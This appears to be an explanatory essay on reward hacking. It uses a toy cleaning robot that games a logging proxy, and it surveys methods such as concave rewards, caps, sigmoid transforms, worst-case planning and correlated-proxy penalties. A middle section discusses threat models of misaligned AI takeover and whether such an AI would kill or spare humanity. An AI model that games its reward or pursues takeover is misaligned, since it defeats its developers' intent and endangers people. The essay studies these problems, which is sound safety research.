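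For a robot that averages two rooms and six entries, the slope gives cleaning 0.059 per unit of effort and logging 0.102, so training should move it towards logging. At one room and nine entries, both earn 0.083. The temporary reward is then at the switch point and doesn't favor the mixture over either corner, so a learner that fully maximized each temporary reward could keep jumping between corners. Lin and colleagues instead update the policy gradually and at the end pick at random among the policies from all rounds. Because the objective is concave, this mixture scores at least as well as those policies do on average. They prove that for smooth objectives, in environments with a suitable linear structure, the number of trial runs needed grows with the required accuracy at the same rate as for ordinary rewards.

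### Experiments with concave rewards

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, trained agents with a function that gives

log(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses

One approach applies a function with diminishing returns to the agent's estimate of each objective's total and adds up the results. Losses count for more than gains, so the sum gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst.

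In one task, an agent moves between a food tile, a drink tile and an empty tile between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink, while each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The plain sum of these changes is 0.01 per step on the food tile and 0.002 on the drink tile, so an agent maximizing it would stay on the food tile while the drink runs out. Agents trained on the plain sum settled on one resource. Agents trained on the concave function also had past totals in their state, and they spent 57% of their time on the drink tile and 11% on the food tile.

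That is about 5.3 steps of drinking for each step of eating. If we ignore a small drain on the empty tile, neither resource declines when the ratio is between 4.5 and 5.6. The agents' mixture is therefore explained mostly by the need to keep both supplies up, and little by the equal weights.

Flattening the reward too quickly can also lead to neglect. When Smith and colleagues added a gold tile worth 1.6 per step, agents that used a logarithm for gains spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on it. Agents that used −exp(−x) throughout, which is almost flat for large gains, spent 40 steps on it.

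Results in four tasks about avoiding side effects were less consistent. In one, an agent can reach its goal fastest by leaving doors open behind it. Agents trained with the concave function closed the doors and scored 43 on a measure they could not see, while agents trained with the plain sum scored 25. But the plain sum also reached 43 when Smith and colleagues made the penalty for open doors ten times as large. In a box-pushing task, the concave function scored only 4.4 out of a possible 40 with the original penalty. It reached 40 with a penalty ten times as large, while the plain sum needed a penalty a hundred times as large to reach the same score. In these two tasks, the concave function worked over a wider range of weights than the plain sum, but the choice of weights still mattered.

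*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two older language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a task with diminishing returns. At each of 100 steps, a model divided up to 10 units between two objectives. It was shown a separate reward for each objective, based on the logarithm of that objective's running total, and a penalty for imbalance between the totals. The totals started at 110 and 120, so the best plan was to even them out and then give each objective 5 units per step.

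In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly for a few steps, then gave all 10 to the first objective in every step from the eleventh to the end. The final totals were 1,076 for the first objective and 154 for the second, so another unit for the second would have added about seven times as much reward as another for the first. In the final step, the model gained about 0.9 from the logarithmic rewards and lost 460 to the imbalance penalty. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with the hint at totals of 125 and 1,105. Other runs went well, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often each outcome occurred.

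They suggest that training on linear sums may have made the models tend to pursue one objective, and that training on concave rewards might correct this. They also suggest that the models simply repeated their recent actions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody trained the models on these rewards. A maximizer would have balanced the totals, so the collapse was a failure to maximize the concave reward, which the models could see at every step.

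## Rewards with an upper limit

Designers can also stop rewarding a feature once the robot has produced a certain amount of it. Suppose that in each shift the robot earns credit for at most six rooms and six log entries, with equal weights:

r = 0.5 min(g, 6) + 0.5 min(p, 6)

The first six entries return 0.5 per unit of effort, and later ones return nothing. With a budget of 12 units, the robot writes six entries and then uses the other 6 units to clean two rooms, because cleaning still returns 0.17 per unit. With 24 units, it writes six entries and cleans six rooms.

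The exchange argument still applies below the limits. The robot raises the feature with the highest return per unit of effort to its limit, then moves to the next highest, until its effort runs out. Suppose it has B units of effort, logging has the higher return per unit of effort, and both features have a limit of K. The robot then cleans (B − K)/3 rooms, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of K.

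| Effort available | Clean rooms, limit of 3 | Clean rooms, limit of 6 | Clean rooms, limit of 12 | Clean rooms, no limit | Most rooms possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 24 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 48 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 16 |

If the limit is too high, the robot uses its whole budget on the log and cleans nothing. If it is too low, the robot leaves rooms dirty when it has effort to spare. The best limit is B/4. The robot then uses its whole budget to bring both features up to the limit, and cleans three quarters of the rooms it could have cleaned. To find this limit, the designers have to know the budget and how much effort each job takes.

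The weights now determine only which feature the robot maximizes first. With 12 units of effort and a limit of six, it cleans two rooms if the cleaning weight is below 0.75 and four if it is above. With 24 units, it cleans six rooms at any positive weights. Under the linear reward, the robot would put all the extra effort into the same feature.

Limits also work well against proxies that take very little effort. If a log entry took a hundredth of a unit, the robot would fill the log with 0.06 units and clean 3.98 rooms. If entries took their original effort and the robot could also earn credit for up to six chimes, at a quarter of a unit each, it would clean 1.5 rooms instead of two. But the designers have to limit every proxy with a higher return than cleaning. If they don't limit the chimes, the robot spends its whole shift on them.

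### Limits on answers and limits on totals

The limit of six applies to the total for a shift. Developers of language models often limit the reward for each answer instead, which may not help. If every answer earns either 0 or 1, the expected reward is still linear in how often the model gives each answer, so the thousandth short guess earns as much as the first. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, no answer could earn more than 1 for brevity, but the model learned to guess every time.

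The same thing happens if the robot's designers limit how much of each feature counts per step. A step of logging adds one entry, and a step of cleaning adds a third of a room. With a limit of half a unit, logging earns 0.25 and cleaning 0.17, so the robot still logs for the whole shift. With a limit of a fifth of a unit, both jobs earn 0.1 and the robot has no reason to prefer either job. With equal weights, no limit that applies equally to both features makes the robot prefer cleaning.

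A limit on the total does make a difference, but the robot's state then has to include the running total, as it does with other rewards that level off.

### Smooth limits on learned scores

The reward model used to train a language model gives each answer a score with no fixed maximum. Some researchers pass this score through a function that levels off, usually based on the sigmoid

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

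which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0. In the standard model of human comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their scores.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. They want the trained model to produce answers as the original model would, but only good ones. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each original probability by an exponential function of the reward, so the reward that achieves this is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

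u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the answer's score and r_ref is the reference answer's. The slope of u is close to 1 far below the reference and close to zero far above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the penalty strength set to 1, training on the original scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

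The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their original scores add up to the same total. If the two judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both. That probability is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second, so training favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

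Wang and colleagues tested this with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, comparing the transformed sum with the best weighted sum of the original scores. According to a larger reward model not used in training, the model trained with the transformed sum gave more answers that improved on the original model's typical answer in both respects. This held even when the model had changed little and had little chance to exploit the scores, so they attribute that part of the gain to how the rewards combine. In separate tests with a single reward, the transformation also reduced shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

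The reference works much like the limit on the log. If it is too low, the reward levels off while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set it to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on a prompt. Lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward level off earlier, which shifts training towards the other.

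Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm:

u = σ(r − r_ref)

This reward has both a lower and an upper limit, while the logarithm has no lower limit. The reward is averaged over up to ten reference answers from the original model. The model's first answers score about the same as these references, so training starts where the reward curve is steepest.

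They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using the same reward scores processed in several ways. Another language model then compared its answers from before and after this training, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
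| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaling to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits rose along with the scores. The result for rescaling is more surprising, because rescaling is linear and so never levels off. Rescaling and the sigmoid both shrink the reward relative to the KL penalty, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also raised the win rate. Some of the sigmoid's benefit may therefore come from its scale rather than its shape.

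The sigmoid did little to improve the model's peak performance during training. It mainly kept performance high for longer, so the developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right time. This benefit was smaller with GRPO and less evident for Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse even without the sigmoid.

This method levels off the score as a whole, after the reward model has combined its features. Since the sigmoid always rises with the score, it doesn't change which answer is best. If the cleaning robot maximized σ(0.5g + 0.5p − 2), it would still write twelve entries. The sigmoid changes the robot's behavior only if something else, such as a KL penalty, constrains the robot. When the robot chose one job at random for the whole shift, it still logged with probability 98% at a penalty strength of 1. With the sigmoid, that probability would be 62%. At a strength of 0.1, it would be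 more than 99% even with the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues transform each reward before adding the rewards together, which can change which answer is best.

### Reducing the weight of a reward the model already earns

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight on a reward as the model's average approaches the maximum. They normalize each reward separately within its group of answers and then give reward k the weight

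w_k(1 − s_k)^γ

where s_k is the average reward in the current batch as a fraction of the possible range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 95% of the answers in a batch earn the full reward for brevity and 20% are correct. With equal original weights and γ = 0.75, correctness gets (0.8/0.05)^0.75 = 8 times the weight of brevity.

The adjustment depends on the average over many answers, so it acts more like a limit on the total than on each answer. Brevity becomes less valuable once most answers are short, though a short answer still earns the same raw reward.

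Compared with separate normalization alone, the method raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with the method averaged 26.6% accuracy instead of 22.8%, but its answers averaged 459 tokens instead of 333. Each of these results came from a single training run. In another experiment, with two or three runs per method, the method averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for separate normalization and 33.2% for ordinary GRPO. Before training, the model had scored 47.8% with answers more than twice as long.

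The method assumes that a reward far from its maximum still has room to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that this may be wrong, for example if part of the reward is out of reach. The adjustment also favors whichever reward is harder to earn, whether or not it is the one the developers care about. It requires separate rewards with known limits, so a developer who has only one learned score for cleaning and logging together can't tell which of the two is close to its maximum.

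### Spending effort to be certain

Capping an agent's reward may not limit what it does to be sure of earning it. In a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the example of an enchanted broom that fills a cauldron. The broom earns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can increase its expected reward by using any spare resources to become surer.

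The cleaning robot has the same problem if it can't be sure its entries count. Suppose each entry has a 10% chance of failing to register, and the robot never learns which failed. After six entries, there is a 47% chance that at least one is missing, so a seventh is worth 0.21, more than the 0.17 from a unit of cleaning. An eighth is worth only 0.07. With 12 units of effort, the robot writes seven entries and cleans 1.67 rooms instead of two.

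In this case, the other feature keeps the robot from putting much effort into certainty. With 48 units of effort, it would clean six rooms and, having no other use for the rest, write 30 entries to be sure of getting credit for six.

One possible fix is to penalize the agent for effort. If each unit reduced the robot's reward by 0.001, it would stop after ten entries, because the eleventh would add only about 0.0007. But the penalty has to cover everything the designers don't want the agent to use or damage. Another is to restrict which actions the agent considers. A chess program that chooses only among legal moves doesn't acquire more computers to raise its chance of winning. This works for chess because people can list the legal moves, but it is harder for an agent that acts in the world.

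A limit also makes risky plans less attractive. Suppose an agent already expects a reward of 0.999 out of 1, and a plan to seize more resources would raise this to 1 if it worked and reduce it to 0 if it failed. The agent should try the plan only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. If the reward had no limit and success would multiply it by a million, a chance of just over one in a million would be enough.

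Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a similar idea to preferences that developers didn't intend. It argues that refusing to satisfy a preference that is easy to satisfy gives an AI a needless reason to work against its developers. It recommends that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, provided that this doesn't make it less useful or substantially risk making it more ambitiously misaligned.

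In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that an AI may have many preferences, and that a single one without a limit would lead it to use all the resources left after satisfying the others. The cleaning robot would do the same if its designers forgot to limit one feature, but it would first raise any limited feature with a higher return to its limit.

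### Would a small weight on people be enough?

This order matters in a dispute about what would happen if misaligned AIs took over the world. Suppose such an AI puts a small weight on human welfare and a much larger one on something else. Whether it would leave people anything depends partly on whether its reward for human welfare has an upper limit.

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for using all available resources for its own aim, and proportionally less for using fewer. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of those resources and adds a fixed reward of two billionths, the AI will keep them alive. Now suppose it instead gets 1 for each galaxy it uses for its own aim and 0.4 for each galaxy it gives to people, with no limit on either reward. It will give people nothing, even though the weight on them is far larger than in the first case.

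Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things as well as the sun's, so it would have no reason to leave either alone. It might also want to stop people from building a rival. Soares added that making an AI care even a little about people would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

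Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in a comment that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed people. He pointed out that people would spend more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many things they barely care about. AI preferences may be just as messy. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mainly because AIs might fight each other, kill people to win power, or have preferences that conflict with human survival.

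Soares answered that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something like humans. But it might then replace people with a version it liked better, much as people who protect nature might change it to reduce wild animals' suffering. Soares also said that the post was meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether an AI would be indifferent and, if not, exactly what it would care about.

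In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky estimated that an AI that had enclosed the sun would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight. This is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, and Arnault would say no. The comparison shows that the small size of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. It does not answer Christiano's argument, which depends on the AI placing some value on people.

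Ryan Greenblatt makes a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive and that this motivation would be enough. It might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, were racing against other AIs, or neglected such a minor priority. Including other causes of death, such as the takeover itself, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction. These are rough personal guesses, and Greenblatt describes the topic as very speculative.

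Both sides accept that keeping people alive would take few of the AI's resources. They disagree more about what the AI's reward would depend on. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having some humanlike preferences is different from having all human values at a low weight. In the second case, the human values would matter once the AI's other preferences were satisfied. But even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could lead an AI to grant wishes that destroy people, or to count worms as people. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the people it kept.

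A reader's comment on Greenblatt's post gives a numerical example. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives people to use as they like, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would give up to 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give them a star to use. The number of people alive limits the total penalty for killing, but nothing comparable limits the rewards for stars.

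The commenter gives this outcome only about a 1% chance. If training did leave an AI with some preference about humans, the commenter thinks it would more likely fill its world with crude simulated people who praise its work all day. In that case, the AI would have learned to value praise that usually came from satisfied people, and simulations could supply it with fewer resources.

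## Planning when the split between goal and proxy is treated as unknown

Designers can also keep the reward linear, without diminishing returns or upper limits, and have the robot treat the weights as unknown. The training examples fit every pair of weights that sums to 1, so the robot could consider all of these pairs, rather than only 0.5 and 0.5, and look for a plan that does well across them.

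The simplest approach is to average. If the robot considers every cleaning weight between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected reward of a plan is

E[w_g] g + E[w_p] p = 0.5g + 0.5p

This is the linear reward the robot started with, so it still writes twelve entries. Other probabilities change the average weights, but the average reward is still linear, so some corner is always optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward, so the robot gains nothing from knowing how uncertain it is.

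### Would both sides accept an extreme plan?

*When Goodharting is optimal* argues that the extreme plan is sometimes the right one. Without diminishing returns, the robot in its example stays on the left square forever, because the reward for standing there is slightly more likely to be the true one than the reward for standing on the right.

Suppose one person cares only about the right square. Once the probabilities are known, that person would rather have the robot go right, or at least alternate. But if they had to choose a rule in advance, their square would be equally likely to turn out more or less probable than the other. If the robot always stays on the more probable square, they have an even chance of getting every turn, so they get half the turns on average. If it walks back and forth, it spends half its time on the centre square, and they get only a quarter. Someone who cares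 only about the left square would reason the same way, so both would accept the extreme rule.

This defense requires the two rewards to be in the same position, and Armstrong describes several ways they might not be. The true reward may usually be the less probable one. Learning methods often favor simple rewards, while what people want tends to be complicated. In the extreme case, the true reward is not among the candidates, so no choice of probabilities will help. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

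The true reward may also be harder to earn. Suppose the cleaning robot considers two candidate rewards, one that counts only clean rooms and one that counts only log entries, and gives one a probability of 60% and the other 40%. The robot cleans only if the clean-room reward has a probability above 75%, so it writes log entries whichever reward has the 60%. Someone who wants clean rooms gets none in either case and has no reason to accept the rule.

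Armstrong proposes normalizing the candidates, for example by dividing each by the maximum reward the robot could get from it. With rooms divided by 4 and entries by 12, a unit of effort earns a twelfth under either candidate, so the robot does whichever job is more likely to be the goal. Armstrong adds that every standard method of normalizing introduces small distortions. The result also depends on which candidates the robot starts with. If it normalizes every split between 0 and 1 and considers them all equally likely, the average gives cleaning about 1.6 times the weight of logging. The robot still writes twelve entries, because it cleans only if that ratio reaches 3.

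An extreme plan does less damage if some action serves both candidate rewards. Armstrong adds two squares to the example, one worth 0.7 per turn under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, and another with these values reversed. The robot now stays on the first new square, which is worth 0.60 on average, compared with 0.50 for the left square. Someone who cares only about the right reward gets 0.5 per turn instead of nothing. A robot that maximized only the more probable reward would have stayed on the left square. But if the new squares are worth 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other, the robot chooses the one worth more under the left reward. Someone who cares only about the right reward then gets −0.1 per turn, which is worse than if the robot had done nothing.

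### Planning for the worst split

The robot can instead choose the plan that earns the most under the least favorable weights. If the weights are not negative and sum to 1, the reward for a plan is p + w_g(g − p). This changes in a straight line as w_g goes from 0 to 1, so it is lowest at one of the ends, where it equals p or g. The worst case is therefore

min(g, p)

This function is concave. If the robot has more of one feature than the other, it can raise the minimum by moving effort to the other, so the best plan has g = p. With 12 units of effort, that means three clean rooms and three log entries, which earn 3 under every split.

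This is mixed behavior within a single outcome, although every candidate reward is linear and the effort per unit is constant. The robot spends 9 units on cleaning and 3 on logging, so more effort goes to the feature that takes more effort to produce. In general, it cleans

B/(c_g + c_p)

rooms with a budget of B. If an entry took only a hundredth of a unit, it would clean 3.99 rooms. Proxies that take very little effort, which are the most damaging under a linear reward, do the least harm here.

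If the designers apply the worst case to average totals instead of each shift's totals, the robot can also randomize. If it cleans for the whole shift with probability three quarters and otherwise logs for the whole shift, it averages three rooms and three entries per shift.

The method comes from work on learning from an expert's demonstrations. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) explains that Syed and Schapire (2007) restricted the weights in this way, which reduces the search for the worst case to checking one entry per feature.

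The robot chooses three rooms and three entries whenever the cleaning weights it considers range from below the switch point of 0.75 to above it, even if they don't cover every split from 0 to 1. If the whole range lies below 0.75, the worst-case plan is twelve entries. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore cleans only if it considers some split under which cleaning is the best plan.

A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations leave the reward of one tile unknown. An agent that plans with the average reward crosses the tile, because it values the crossing at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. An agent that subtracts two standard deviations values the crossing at 2.7 and takes the detour.

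For the cleaning robot, if all splits are equally likely, the standard deviation is about 0.29 times the difference between g and p. The robot writes twelve entries if it subtracts less than 0.87 standard deviations, and does three of each if it subtracts more. The switch between these plans is as sudden as it was for the weights.

### The price of caution

The designers get three clean rooms instead of the four they could have had. Other cautious rules give up more.

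| Rule | Clean rooms | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 0 | 12 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 3 | 3 |
| Highest worst-case reward after normalizing | 2 | 6 |
| Smallest worst-case shortfall from the best plan | 1 | 9 |

Minimax-regret training is based on the last rule. The rule leads to a lot of logging because a robot that only cleaned would fall twelve short if entries were what mattered, while a robot that only logged would fall four short if rooms were what mattered.

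The robot gives up more cleaning as the number of candidates grows, because it has to produce some of everything that might matter. If nine proxies had accompanied cleaning in training and each took 1 unit of effort, the robot would clean one room and use three quarters of its effort on the proxies.

The worst case also depends on where the robot starts counting. Suppose the building already has 20 clean rooms and the robot counts the total, while the log starts empty. There are then always fewer log entries than clean rooms, so the robot writes twelve entries. The starting count doesn't affect a robot that maximizes the average, because the 20 rooms add the same reward to every plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that worst-case planning needs a reference point. Of the three they compared, the average features from training worked best, though they expect the best choice to depend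 on the situation.

So far we have assumed that neither feature can be harmful, so no weight has been negative. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) criticizes this assumption in an earlier method because it requires designers to know in advance which features are good. The training data also fit a cleaning weight of 101 and a logging weight of −100. If the weights can be any numbers that sum to 1, a plan's reward, p + w_g(g − p), has no lower limit when g ≠ p, so only plans with g = p are safe.

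When weights can be negative, the robot still does three of each, but it rejects anything that separates the two features, even if it looks like an improvement. Suppose it could drive a circuit that yielded 3.5 clean rooms and 10 entries. It would take the circuit if weights had to be nonnegative, since the worst case would be 3.5, but it refuses when they can be negative because the extra entries might be very harmful. It can only do what it did in training, where every room had exactly one entry. If the training software still runs and logs each room automatically, the robot cleans four rooms, as the designers want.

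### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined uncertainty about the weights with worst-case planning in 2017. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment they have in mind. If the true weights are w, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

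exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behavior in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot works backwards from the written reward to a distribution over true weights. Two sets of weights that score all training behavior equally fit the written reward equally well, so it cannot tell the robot which is right. For the cleaning robot, this is true of every split.

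"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on maps of dirt, grass and a target. The designer's map had no lava, but 5% of the squares on the test maps did. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design to plan cautiously mostly avoided it. In the test with two sensors that disagreed about lava, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. This is like choosing a plan by min(g, p), where a high score on one feature cannot make up for a low score on the other.

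In a harder test, the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each square and no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was fitted directly to those numbers. It did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The labels are a nonlinear function of the raw numbers, so the robot had more trouble finding a linear reward that matched the behavior and working out how uncertain that reward was.

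Taking the worst weights separately at each step worked better in these tests than taking them once for the whole route. The researchers suspect this is because the robot had only a sample of the possible weights. This version wouldn't work for the cleaning robot, because a step of cleaning adds no log entries and a step of logging cleans no rooms. Every step therefore has a worst case of zero, which is no better than doing nothing.

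They acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It would steer around a giant pot of gold.

### Staying where the proxy is reliable

In large environments, a robot can't list every reward that fits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that some base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as when optimizing the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

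Let a be the proxy reward a new policy gains over the base policy, in standard deviations. Let X be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies. To calculate X, take each situation the new policy visits, divide the new policy's rate of visits by the base policy's, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

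(a − √((1 − r²)X))/r

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 when X is 1. When X is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

The more common KL penalty can stay small for rare exploits that make X large. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising an event's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 gives a KL divergence of only 0.01 but makes X about 100.

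Laidlaw and colleagues also measure the divergence between the situations the policies reach, as well as between their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked much like the base policy but led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in four environments.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Chat model |
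|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancies | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not trained |

The chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking in all four, and in the traffic and glucose simulations its results were close to those of training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, whose proxy leaves out political costs, it missed most of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, but designers could not normally measure the true reward to choose that strength.

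The cleaning robot shows that relying on the correlation alone can be dangerous. In training, its proxy and goal match perfectly, so r = 1 and the recommended penalty strength, which is proportional to √(1 − r²), is zero. But the theorem covers only policies that never do anything the base policy never does. Since the robot never logged a dirty room in training, only that condition protects against its doing so later. If designers measured a perfect correlation and dropped the penalty, the robot would log twelve entries without cleaning any rooms.

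### The worst reward that fits the correlation

The 2026 paper on correlated proxies by Liu and colleagues replaces this bound with the exact worst case. They consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favorable one. The worst-case gain in true reward is

ra − √(1 − r²) √(X − a²)

With r = 0.8 and both a and X equal to 1, the exact formula guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. But both formulas are positive exactly when a is greater than √((1 − r²)X), so the same policies count as improvements under either one, although the exact formula changes which policy looks best.

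The worst reward in such a broad set can be absurd, and planning for it can make an agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also developed a version limited to linear rewards with known features and nonnegative weights. This version is closest to the cleaning robot's choice of three rooms and three entries. The next table gives results in standard deviations, where zero is the base policy's reward.

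| Method | Traffic, true reward | Traffic, worst linear reward | Pandemic, true reward | Pandemic, worst linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.9 | −0.69 | −1.0 | −2.41 |
| Worst case over all correlated rewards | 12.7 | −0.06 | 1.3 | −1.11 |
| Worst case over linear rewards | 16.5 | 0.20 | 3.7 | 0.65 |

Only the linear version beat the base policy under every linear reward in the set. In the traffic simulation, the broader version achieved about a quarter less true reward than the chi-squared penalty, but its worst case over all correlated rewards was −268, compared with −19,600 for the chi-squared penalty. These figures exclude situations the base policy never visited, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

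The linear version's advantage depends on having the right features. When Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, the linear version's worst case fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic. That was worse than the broader version in traffic but still better in the pandemic.

Designers also have to choose the correlation r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, because traffic policies trained for r = 0.3 did better than those trained for r = 0.9. Even when the evaluation assumed r = 0.9, the worst case was −22 for policies trained at 0.3 and −9,330 for those trained at 0.9. A perfectly optimized policy could not do worse than another at the value it was trained for, so some of the difference must come from imperfect training rather than the choice of r.

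### Averaging, caution and asking

In 2021 Armstrong compared averaging with worst-case planning and preferred averaging. Suppose there are a trillion trillion quantities, and it would be terrible if one particular quantity fell below zero, but nobody knows which. A worst-case planner protects all of them, whatever else it must give up. If one is already below zero, the planner will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. An agent that averages can weigh that chance against what it would lose.

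Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason to expect worst-case planning to avoid some problem can build that reason into the rewards being averaged. For the cleaning robot, adjusting the probabilities of the splits wouldn't be enough, because no average of linear rewards makes three rooms and three entries better than every other plan. The designers could add min(g, p) as another candidate, in case both features are necessary. If the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the splits, the robot does three of each only when the new candidate has a probability above one half. The designers would find such a high probability hard to justify, since they don't value the log at all.

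Armstrong says the argument is not fully proven, and accepts that worst-case planning might be safer in practice if people are bad at listing and weighing their own concerns. That exception seems important for split weights, because the designers don't know which proxies the robot has learned and so can't easily include the right candidates in an average. But worst-case planning also fails if the goal is missing from the candidates.

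Both methods assume that the robot can't learn anything more about the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops this idea for robots with linear rewards. Its robot uses statistical patterns in the teaching data to detect which features the data leave undetermined, then asks about them.

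The robot's choice of question affects whether the answer changes its plan. Suppose the cleaning robot considers all splits equally likely and asks its designers whether one clean room is better than one log entry. If they choose the room, the cleaning weight must be above 0.5. Its average is then 0.75, which is the switch point, so a robot that averages has no reason to prefer cleaning, and a worst-case planner still cleans three rooms and writes three entries. If the robot instead asks whether one clean room is better than three entries, which take the same effort, choosing the room means the weight is above 0.75. Both the averaging robot and the worst-case planner then clean four rooms.
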